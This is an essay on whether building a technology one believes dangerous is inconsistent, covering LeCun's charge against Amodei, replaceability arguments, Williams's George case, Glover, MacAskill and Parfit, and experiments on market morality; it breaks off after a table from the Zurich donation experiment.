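# Whether believing a technology is dangerous is inconsistent with developing it

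## What the charge of inconsistency says and assumes

People who develop a technology sometimes warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Some of the physicists who built the first nuclear weapons feared what would follow, some biologists who alter viruses call their own experiments risky, and the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that AI could kill a large part of humanity. Critics answer that anyone who believed this would stop, or that continuing despite the belief is wrong. Defenders answer that the technology will arrive whoever builds it, and that careful people should be among the builders. Both sides often fail to separate three questions: whether a builder's beliefs and conduct are consistent, whether the builder holds those beliefs at all, and whether the conduct is right.

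In 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the charge against Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'," LeCun wrote in reply to a question about Amodei on the social network Threads, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. A doomer expects AI to end in disaster, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) would match people across most intellectual work. LeCun saw two possible explanations. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought that only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI. Salon (2024) had published much the same complaint a year earlier, questioning why people so worried about the race to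 AGI were taking part in it.

Amodei has denied having a superiority complex, though in reply to someone else. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had reportedly said that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. His denial is weak evidence, since someone with that complex would be unlikely to admit it. His statements on policy are slightly better evidence. Anthropic points out that he has argued for a national transparency standard for all AI developers, itself included, and Rogelberg (2025) quoted him as "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies".

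LeCun gave a third explanation in the same exchange when he called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", which would make Amodei sincere but mistaken. He used the word "deluded" again in the interview reported in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Seven weeks later he returned to the accusation of pretence, writing that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", in a post quoted in Faisal (2026), *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. The two accusations could both be true, since a person can exaggerate a fear they hold, but they require quite different evidence.

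### The missing premises

"This technology is dangerous" does not contradict "I am building it", just as "motorcycles are dangerous" does not contradict "I ride one". The fault critics have in mind, if there is one, is a practical inconsistency, a clash between a person's beliefs, aims and actions. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and then takes no step towards it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the precise pattern, in which a person intends an end, believes that a certain step is necessary for it, and does not intend to take that step.

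LeCun's remark includes a belief and an activity but no aim. To show a practical inconsistency, a critic has to add that the builder wants to avoid the catastrophe more than they want whatever the work brings in, believes their own work makes the catastrophe more likely, and sees no benefit large enough to make up for the added danger. Continuing the work defeats the builder's own purpose only when all of these premises hold.

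Even proof that a builder is inconsistent would establish less than critics tend to suppose. Kiesewetter and Worsnip say that incoherence lies in a combination of attitudes, and on what philosophers call the wide-scope view, a person can fix it by changing any one of them. Their example is Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the rival, narrow-scope view, rationality requires her to intend to do it, whereas on the wide-scope view she can drop the belief instead. An incoherent builder could likewise stop building, decide that the danger is small, or come to care less about it, but only stopping would satisfy the critic.

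Consistency is also an easy standard to meet. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a baseball fan who overrates her evidence that the Orioles will win today. Her belief is badly supported, but it is consistent with the rest of her attitudes. Similarly, a developer who overrates his own carefulness can hold a badly supported belief without being inconsistent.

### Risk with and without the developer

Most defenders of AI companies attack the premise that the builder's own work raises the danger. Anthropic is the best-known safety-motivated developer, meaning an organisation that builds a technology it calls dangerous and gives lowering the danger as a main reason. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith concede that the company is in a "peculiar position" but write, "We don't think this is a contradiction; rather, it's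 a calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the front than developers who care less about safety. This is a conditional justification, a reason for taking part that holds only while some fact holds, in this case that powerful AI is coming regardless.

Checking the bet means comparing the chance of catastrophe if the developer takes part with the chance if it stays out (the counterfactual risk). Taking part lowers the risk only if the first number is smaller than the second, regardless of how large either is on its own. By their own estimates, a developer that expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if it takes part and 22% if it stays out lowers the risk by taking part, while a developer whose figures are 1% and 0.5% raises it.

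Whether a developer lowers the risk of catastrophe by joining depends partly on how likely others are to build the technology without it. Suppose that if the developer stays out, others build the technology with probability *q*, and that catastrophe then follows with probability *c*. The risk without the developer is *q* × *c*. Suppose also that if the developer joins, the technology certainly arrives, and the chance of catastrophe is *d*. Joining lowers the risk only if *d* is less than *q* × *c*. If *c* is 20% and others are certain to build, *d* has to be below 20%. If others are 90% likely to build, *d* has to be below 18%. If they are 50% likely to build, *d* has to be below 10%, and the developer would have to halve the danger just to keep the overall risk the same.

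The replaceability argument, that taking part does little or no harm because someone else would do the same work, amounts to saying that *q* is close to 1. By itself, it shows at most that the danger is the same whether or not the developer joins. Anyone who says that joining *reduces* the danger must also claim that a careful builder makes *d* smaller than *c*. An estimate of *d* must include both the developer's own precautions and its effect on other developers, who may hurry or take less care when they face another competitor (the race effect).

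Comparing the developer's own estimates shows whether it is consistent. Judging whether its conduct is justified requires the estimates that the evidence supports, which may be much less favorable to the developer.

### Benefits, and private gain

A builder may accept that the work adds to the danger and think the benefits justify it. Amodei cites benefits as well as rivals as reasons to build. In the interview Lichtenberg reported, he spoke of his father, who died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. A person with that history could understandably fear a technology and still want it soon.

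The appeal is in tension with the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless, though. If others would build it anyway, they would also deliver most of the cures, and a single developer can take credit only for those that come sooner or would not otherwise come at all. A few years can matter enormously, as the story of Amodei's father shows. But a fair comparison weighs any danger the developer adds against a few years of earlier benefits, not against the whole future of medicine.

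A person who believes a technology is dangerous can consistently develop it out of self-interest, without claiming to do good. Katja Grace makes this argument in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Most of the harm of human extinction would fall on other people, so a person who chooses for private gain will run more risk than is good for everyone, even while sincerely wanting humanity to survive. In one of Grace's examples, a person can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one, but believes that such AI systems are gradually disempowering humanity and is troubled by this. The person still has reason to choose the AI lawyer, because it saves $9,900 and one legal case adds almost nothing to the problem.

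In another example, closer to the AI companies, someone must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. They believe that at some scale a model will threaten humanity's existence, and they think there is a 1 in 100 chance that this model has reached that scale. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their own career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than a tenth of their career, so if they would lose more than that by calling off the project, they deploy. If they also think someone else would deploy in their place, the downside of deploying is even smaller.

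*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this reasoning to an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger. He expects OpenAI or Google to destroy the world whether or not he does his job, but he earns his six- or seven-figure salary only if he does it. Yudkowsky and Soares think such explanations are somewhat overdone, but they quote Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later started an AI company. Musk said that even if it went badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", which is consistent with believing that AI is dangerous.

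### Five readings of the same conduct

Several explanations are possible when a person warns that a technology is dangerous and also develops it. Critics usually allege five, and each needs its own evidence.

A builder is *practically inconsistent* only if they hold the belief, the aim and the intention to build at the same time. Good evidence of this would be an internal estimate that the company's participation raises the total risk, made by people who also say that lowering the risk comes first and who see no offsetting benefit. A public warning alone is far weaker evidence.

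*Insincerity* is stating a belief that one does not hold. Private messages that contradict public ones would be evidence of it, and warnings that change with the audience would be weaker evidence. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from the same online supplement, gives an example of such a change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Before Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns, but not that threat. The discrepancy is real, but it counts against the view that executives invented the danger to impress lawmakers.

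People can sincerely give a warning that turns out to be wrong. In support of LeCun, the Chinese news site 观察者网 recalled in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) that OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, when Amodei was its research vice-president. In a later Cornell study, text from the full version scored 6.91 out of ten for credibility, and text from a version about half its size scored 6.72. OpenAI may well have overrated the danger of releasing the full version, but that does not show that anyone there disbelieved the warning.

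In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke points out that people in AI safety circles have been publishing this argument since at least 2008, when it still sounded like science fiction. This is a good answer to the theory that somebody made up the fear to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about any particular executive, who could have picked up the language from people who meant it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ, so that a person repeats the argument that AI might cause extinction without lying and without quite believing it.

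Most people call this kind of inconsistency *hypocrisy*, often too soon. Isserow and Klein (2017) note in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* that people's words and deeds may also fail to match because they changed their minds or gave in to temptation. On their account, hypocrites are people who have undermined their claim to moral authority, meaning their standing to guide and judge others, through such a mismatch. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes a tradition that ties hypocrisy to pretence from one that ties it to exception-seeking, where a person applies standards to others but not to himself. A developer that demanded limits on its rivals and refused them for itself would fit the exception-seeking account. So it matters whether Anthropic wanted to outlaw other companies' open models, as LeCun says, or wants disclosure rules that also bind Anthropic, as the company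 says.

Openness seems to weaken the charge. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* reports experiments in which people disliked those who condemned an act and secretly did it, because the condemnation falsely signalled good conduct. They did not think badly of those who condemned the act but admitted to doing it. Anthropic says openly that it is building a technology it fears, but it does not admit to doing wrong, so the experiments fit its case only loosely.

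*Weakness of will*, in the traditional sense, means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) introduces it with two examples. Julie picks a holiday that she knows is the more expensive one, which is not puzzling, since she evidently thinks it worth the money. Joseph is puzzling because he does one thing while convinced that another would be better all things considered. Calling a technology "dangerous" is like calling a holiday "expensive", in that it identifies a drawback without settling whether the choice is best overall. To demonstrate weakness of will, a critic would need to find a builder who admits, while building, that it would be better on the whole to stop.

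The philosopher Richard Holton, whose view the same entry describes, uses the term differently, to mean giving up a resolution under the very temptation it was meant to withstand. His definition is easier to test on a company because some developers publish a stopping condition, a finding or event on which they say they would halt. A developer that reaches its condition and continues because halting has become costly looks weak-willed in Holton's sense, unless it had a good reason to revise the condition.

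A builder can be coherent, sincere, candid and resolute and still be guilty of *plain wrongdoing*, which is doing something that nobody should do. Newport makes this charge in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. He accepts that Anthropic's staff believe what they say about human extinction, and finds their conduct shocking for that reason. The evidence that matters for this charge is how large the risk is, who bears it, and what else the builder could have done, more than the builder's state of mind.

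Yudkowsky and Soares support the charge by comparing AI with bridges. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%, which is at least ten thousand times higher. The comparison fairly shows how much danger people in AI have grown used to. Judging Anthropic takes a further step, because Amodei's figure covers the technology as a whole, and the case for or against the company depends on how much its presence changes that figure. But a developer who argues that others would do worse should explain what it has done to stop them, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone who truly dreaded both outcomes would at least raise the idea of an international treaty.

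### What carrying on shows about belief

Many critics infer developers' beliefs from their conduct, arguing that if they really thought the technology was dangerous, they would stop. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held an extreme version of this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a person who sincerely judges that he ought to do something does it whenever he is able, so his choices infallibly reveal his principles. But people often seem to act against their own judgement. Hare's view also doesn't apply directly to the belief that AI might kill everyone, which is a judgement about what might happen rather than about what one ought to do.

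Conduct is still evidence of belief, and its strength can be calculated. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who build a technology and publicly call it catastrophic, half believe the warning. If 60% of the believers and 90% of the non-believers carry on building, 30 believers and 45 non-believers remain. Believers then make up 40% of the 75 still building, so learning that one of these people carries on should lower the estimated probability that he or she believes the warning from 50% to 40%.

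An observer learns more from a resignation than from someone staying, because most people in the example stay whatever they believe. With the same figures, 20 believers and 5 non-believers leave, so the estimated chance that someone who quits is a believer rises to 80%.

The estimated chance that someone still at work is a believer depends heavily on the share of believers who would keep working. If that share were 5% instead of 60%, the estimate would fall to about 5%, and LeCun's suspicion of dishonesty would be well founded. If it were 85%, the estimate would fall only from 50% to just under 49%. A critic who infers disbelief from conduct in effect assumes that almost no one who is truly afraid would keep working because of the calculated bet, the hoped-for cures and the salary combined.

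## George and the weapons laboratory

George is an imaginary chemist who needs a salary and could use the calculated bet to justify working at a weapons laboratory. The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented him for *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In that book, J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that brings about the most happiness overall, and Williams argues against it.

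George has just finished his doctorate, and his poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The chemist isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins it. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man of George's age who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

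George could take the job without practical inconsistency. He wants less weapons research, has reason to think there would be less of it if he took the job, and would be acting on that belief. Williams still thinks George would be wrong to take it, so Williams's objection must be about something other than consistency.

### Negative responsibility and integrity

Williams argues that anyone who judges acts only by their consequences must accept negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refuses the job knowing that the research will go faster without him, he is responsible for the extra speed, even though another chemist does the work. Utilitarians must therefore tell George to take the job, and Williams complains that they must also find this answer obvious.

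People usually resist the argument that George should take the job by saying that doing harm is worse than letting it happen. Williams thinks that distinction matters a great deal but is too unclear to settle hard cases. He also doesn't rely on how bad George would feel, because a utilitarian can count George's misery as one man's discomfort, and as irrational if taking the job was right.

Williams relies instead on what he calls commitments, the projects that people take most seriously and build their lives around. A commitment can be to a person, a career or a cause, such as the abolition of chemical and biological warfare, which is one of his examples. Integrity, in his sense, means acting from the commitments that make up one's character and life. The utilitarian asks George to drop his commitment because the plans of other people, here the laboratory and the keen chemist, have changed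 which choice has the best outcome. Williams calls such a demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". Counting integrity as one more good in the utilitarian's sum wouldn't meet the objection, because George would already have given up his deepest conviction by agreeing to weigh it that way.

Williams pairs George's case with that of Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free; if he declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. The captives are begging him to accept. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, but denies that the answer is obvious. He also insists that Jim's refusal would not *make* Pedro shoot, since Pedro has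 intentions of his own.

Williams doesn't fully explain why George should refuse if Jim should probably accept. He suggests asking how far an objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed by anyone, and how much it matters that the people at risk are present rather than hypothetical, in the future or far away. He also remarks that George's case is on a smaller scale, which may matter more than he allows. Jim can save nineteen people for certain, while George can slow some research by an unknown amount. If the keen chemist were sure to release a plague that George would prevent by taking the job, George would be in much the same position as Jim, and it is hard to believe that his opposition to weapons research should still keep him out of the laboratory. People who compare their situation with George's have to say how large the stakes are, and a developer who expects a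 catastrophe is claiming that they are enormous.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover answered Williams in a 1975 paper that later appeared in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* ("It makes no difference whether or not I do it"). He begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to pursue this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover worries that this replaceability argument excuses too much, since someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or to run the gas chamber at Belsen. But he thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he does, will find the argument hard to refute.

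He separates the claim that one person's act makes *little* difference from the claim that it makes *none*. The first claim often depends on an illusion of size. Saving one person from starvation seems pointless during a famine that threatens millions, though in any other setting people would think it mattered enormously. A scientist's contribution to a weapon can likewise look trivial merely because the programme is so big.

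Some contributions are too small for anyone to notice. A person who runs a heater during a power shortage may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Glover proposes a principle of divisibility for such cases: if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm, not as zero. He defends it with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime and each steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts. This time each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls, because no villager can notice the loss of one bean. The villagers still lose all 10,000 beans. If unnoticeable harms counted for nothing, no bandit would have done anything wrong on the second raid. Under the principle of divisibility, each bandit has taken a hundredth of a hundred lunches, which is one lunch.

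That argument refutes the weapons scientist's claim that his part is too small to matter, but not the claim that somebody else would play exactly the same part. If a spare bandit is waiting outside the village to fill any vacancy, a bandit who stays at home saves no beans, however we divide them up.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that a fair version of the question must describe the situation fully, as in something like "what if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?" The research would then go on much as it would have anyway.

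Glover finds a more promising answer to the scientist in side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might never have chosen. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among people who respect him, and he can campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can get away with, he has to deceive his colleagues every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may also come to despise himself, which Glover thinks is worse than just an unpleasant feeling because people generally need some self-respect to act well.

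Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When a small party wins few votes, people see less point in voting for it next time, so its vote falls again. Refusals to work at a weapons laboratory could build up in the same way if each one made the next a little easier, until the laboratory struggled to hire. Glover admits that people can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow. A scientist should allow for the possibility that his own refusal will start one, but he can't assume that it will.

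Side effects don't always favour refusing the job. Glover describes a little-known scientist with a large family, not much money and almost no chance of other work, which is nearly George's situation, and accepts that taking the weapons job might then be better on balance. Williams also doubts that side effects would change the utilitarian's answer, since George has no public role in which others would treat his choice as a precedent. The two philosophers largely agree about the consequences of George's choice but disagree about whether consequences should settle the matter.

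### Is integrity self-indulgent?

Glover replies to the integrity argument by discussing the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that people who live by this principle keep their own hands clean while others will probably suffer for it. Williams says that people who treat their moral feelings as merely unpleasant experiences lose a sense of who they are. Glover thinks a person can examine a moral feeling and set it aside without losing that sense. An atheist whose parents always took him to church may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday morning, and he is right to ignore the guilt.

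Glover also thinks that readers confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a fine character trait that influenced Jim too strongly. Glover would admire Jim much less if he explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and was protecting his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die.

The joke is a good one, but it works best against Jim, and Williams doesn't tell Jim to refuse. It is also slightly unfair about what acting with integrity involves. George can turn the job down because of what nerve gas does to people, without thinking about his integrity at all.

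Another complaint against George is that he would be taking advantage of people who made sacrifices to refuse such jobs. Glover is unsympathetic to such complaints unless the unfairness adds to someone else's burden. If one man stops pushing a car uphill, the others have to push harder, but nobody finds it harder to vote because a neighbour stayed at home. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, answers that people who care about fairness think unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. That reply has some force in George's case, because his friends who refused such jobs could reasonably resent his accepting one even though it would leave them no worse off.

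Critics of Glover's approach say that if everybody learned to use the excuse, most people would use it badly, because they don't reason very subtly and lean towards their own interests. Experimenters have since measured how people behave when the excuse is available. Glover replies that people are less dim than the critics suggest, and that a moral view can consistently require its followers to keep some of its conclusions quiet. The second reply may be adequate for a private decision about a job, but it is an awkward defence for an organisation that offers the excuse in public.

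### Measuring against a replacement

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, takes replaceability into account when measuring the good a person does. He imagines Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine. Sophie therefore makes a difference of one life a week.

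A rescue example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports this way of counting. Floodwater traps a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them all out. Five people are willing to help, but one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other people without help. If that person stays, the ten die and no more miners are saved. Yet crediting each rescuer with an equal share of the miners would favor staying, because each of the five would count as saving twenty people.

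The same subtraction applies to harm. A person who takes a harmful job and does less damage than the next applicant would have done has, on this measure, done some good. MacAskill writes about people who take well-paid but controversial jobs to give the money away. He includes some jobs in the arms industry but rules out work as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. George has no plans to give his salary away, so he can justify taking the job only by doing less damage than the next applicant would.

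MacAskill gives two conditions under which the harm done in a job need not be a decisive reason against taking it. One is that the worker does no more harm than a replacement would, and to the same people. An engineer at a petrochemical company who causes no more carbon emissions than her replacement would leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people who receive her donations. MacAskill compares her with Jim, because the man Jim shoots was about to die anyway.

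The other condition applies when taking a job changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates in wheat may hurt different poor people from those another trader would have hurt. MacAskill thinks her job can still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect, as when someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would, the benefits have to be much larger than the harm, so killing a hundred civilians to save a hundred and one others would not be justified.

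If the older chemist is right, George would do less harm than his replacement. But George would find it harder than an oil producer to call the harm a side effect, because carbon emissions are a by-product of producing oil, whereas killing people is the purpose of a weapon. He could say that he intends only to slow the research down, but to keep his job he would have to spend part of each week trying to make the weapon work.

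MacAskill answers people who find this reasoning too convenient with the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the Nazi army, eventually with ammunition. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him, so working for an immoral organisation can't always be wrong. But because Schindler deliberately did the job badly and could name the people he saved, his example supports a chemist who means to obstruct the laboratory much more than one who means to do honest work there and happens to be less enthusiastic than his replacement would be.

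### Engels, and what George is committed to

MacAskill grants, at least for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George. He then describes two kinds of people whose integrity gives them no reason to refuse a controversial job. Some have no deep commitment against it, and many students choosing a career haven't yet formed such commitments. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner, for example, may loathe the idea of working for an oil company because people who do so usually damage the climate. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her salary, MacAskill says, integrity requires her to revise her attitude. He also cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist family firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity than he would have by refusing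 the job.

It is not clear that MacAskill can say this and still agree with Williams. If George opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, and his taking the job would mean fewer get made, then his reluctance looks just like the campaigner's mistake. Williams's verdict avoids this problem only if George's commitment is partly about his own conduct, as when a pacifist refuses to fight even though someone else will fight in his place. Many people have commitments like that, and there is nothing confused about them. Engels is an imperfect comparison here too, because his salary paid for a movement against the system he worked in, whereas George's labour would go into the weapons themselves.

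MacAskill also considers practical objections. People in jobs they find repellent may burn out and leave, or their colleagues may corrupt them, so that they lose their ideals and keep the money. He suggests finding like-minded friends, announcing one's plans publicly so that backing out would be embarrassing, or signing a legal deed to give. He also recommends trying the career for a year or two to find out how serious the risks are. He thinks anyone choosing a career should take these risks into account, since they change how much a person can expect to donate, but that they don't undermine his main argument.

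Corruption is a more serious objection for George than for someone who plans to give money away. A deed can bind a donor to hand over money, and everyone can see whether the money arrives. George does good only by being less zealous than the chemist who would otherwise have the job, and no contract can hold him to that. His employer will praise and promote him for fast results. If after five years he has come to work as hard as the other chemist would have, perhaps without noticing, the benefit of his taking the job is gone.

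### Putting numbers on George

Suppose the keen chemist would complete ten steps towards a weapon in a year, and George only six. If the laboratory has one post and is certain to fill it, George slows the research by four steps when he joins, even though he carries out six himself.

George's joining might enlarge the laboratory, if the director finds the money to hire both him and the keen chemist. Together they would complete sixteen steps, so George would have *added* six. The outcome is equally bad if the keen chemist takes a post at another weapons laboratory instead, and Williams never says what becomes of him.

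Let *p* be the chance that the keen chemist still does weapons research somewhere if George takes the post, and let *q* be the chance that the keen chemist takes it if George refuses. If neither takes it, assume the post stays empty and the keen chemist does no weapons research. George can then expect 6 + 10*p* steps if he joins and 10*q* if he refuses.

| Chance that the keen chemist works on weapons anyway (*p*) | Chance that he fills the post if George refuses (*q*) | Steps if George joins | Steps if George refuses |
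|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6 | 10 |
| 100% | 100% | 16 | 10 |
| 20% | 90% | 8 | 9 |
| 20% | 70% | 8 | 7 |

When *q* is 100%, the benefit of joining disappears once *p* reaches 40%. In the last two rows, George can truthfully say that someone else would probably do the job, but his joining slows the research in one row and speeds it up in the other.

*What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft (Parfit 1988), describes people pouring pints of water into a cart that will go out to wounded men in the desert. While the cart has room, each pint gives every man slightly more to drink. Once it is full, an extra pint only makes a pint spill over the side. The replaceability argument suits a laboratory that is like the full cart, with a fixed number of posts and a queue of applicants. A laboratory that would hire every good chemist it could find is like the cart with room, because each person who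 joins adds to what it can do.

### When every chemist has a replacement

Suppose a laboratory needs three chemists, and only six are qualified and willing. Each of the three who work there can truthfully say that someone else would take the job if they refused. But if any four of the six refused, the laboratory could not run and the weapon would not be built.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discusses a starker example, in which two men shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither man makes any difference, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid blaming bystanders, he includes only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

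Parfit's principle is hard to apply to the chemists. Any four of the six could stop the laboratory by refusing, so there are fifteen possible groups of four and no single smallest group. Parfit faced the same problem with five rescuers on a platform that needs only four, and said that his principle needed a further claim. Also, three of the six chemists have done no weapons work and have only been willing to do it. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, observes that Parfit's case rests mainly on intuitions about sets of acts that overdetermine a harm, meaning that there are more than enough acts to cause it. Those intuitions are very strong about two gunmen but less strong about a chemist who would be delighted to see the laboratory close.

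By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* he says that there is never any need to appeal to what a group does together, and that each person should be guided by the effects they have reason to expect from their own act. If George's replacement would be exactly as productive as George, his refusal can't speed up the research, and it might help to stop it if enough others refused too. Parfit's reasoning implies that even a slight chance of stopping the research is reason enough to refuse if George would lose nothing by refusing, but he would lose a salary that his family badly needs.

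When a keener chemist is next in line, George makes things worse if he alone refuses, so he has to predict what other people will do. On the figures above, and assuming no risk that his joining enlarges the laboratory, refusing is better only if the post has more than a 40% chance of staying empty. The other chemist's zeal therefore strengthens George's excuse and also removes the easiest argument for refusing.

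George doesn't have to act alone, though. Parfit also says in his earlier book that someone who has done the best he could on his own may still have failed to do what he ought. He should have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better together, and whether he could have persuaded it. One method Parfit discusses is a conditional promise, which takes effect only if everybody makes it. Each of the six chemists could promise to refuse weapons work if the other five do the same. If one of them won't sign, George is free to take the job and slow the work down as before, so he loses almost nothing by proposing the agreement. Someone who says he would gladly stop if the others did should be keen to try it. Parfit warns that unanimity is hard to get in large groups, and six colleagues could arrange such a promise far more easily than all the chemists in every country.

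### What George does not decide

George can't propose anything of the kind in Williams's example, because he can only accept or refuse the job. Williams concedes that examples like George's arbitrarily restrict the choices, and that examples like Jim's cut off questions about how the person got into the situation. Both limitations matter when someone uses George's case to defend the founder or the head of a laboratory.

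The laboratory existed before George finished his doctorate, and it will go on if he turns the job down. A founder, by contrast, has to claim that someone else would have set up a similar laboratory at about the same time, which is much harder to know than whether one of several applicants will fill a vacancy. If the founder is wrong, he has added a laboratory, along with the people it trains and the rivals it alarms.

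George doesn't run the laboratory either. He can't choose which weapons it studies, how many people it hires or when it stops. Whoever makes those choices can slow the work far more than George could by doing his own job slowly, and can also speed it up far more by attracting money and recruits. Williams could ignore George's example because hardly anyone would hear of it. Many more people would have heard of the example set by the physicist Hans Bethe, who opposed the hydrogen bomb and then worked on it, and even more would hear of one set by the head of a famous company.

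## Experiments on the excuse that someone else would do it

Glover's critics predicted that people who learned the replaceability argument would use it badly. Economists have tested part of that prediction by offering people money to do something most of them consider wrong, and varying whether a refusal would prevent the harm. If more people take the money when refusing would achieve less, the excuse is probably influencing them.

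### Mice and markets

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, gave people in Bonn a choice between money and the life of a mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. The mice they could save were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters kept alive the ones that participants saved.

Of 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46%) took €10 and let their mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, where a seller and a buyer could split €20 if they agreed to let the mouse die, and 26 of 36 sellers (72%) accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% of sellers did so, and sellers asked for only about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk said that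 traders in a big market can tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

That explanation fits only a small part of the result. A seller in a pair had no replacement, so the mouse lived if she refused. Yet the share willing to kill had already risen from 46% to 72% in pairs, and adding competitors raised it by only four more percentage points. The lower price isn't strong evidence either, because competition between sellers lowers the price of almost anything.

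Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, suspected that repetition caused the jump, since Falk and Szech's lone participants chose once, while the traders had ten rounds in which to give in. They separated the effects of trading and repetition in an experiment with 666 students in Zurich, who could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table gives the share who were willing, at least once, to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

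| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding individually | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

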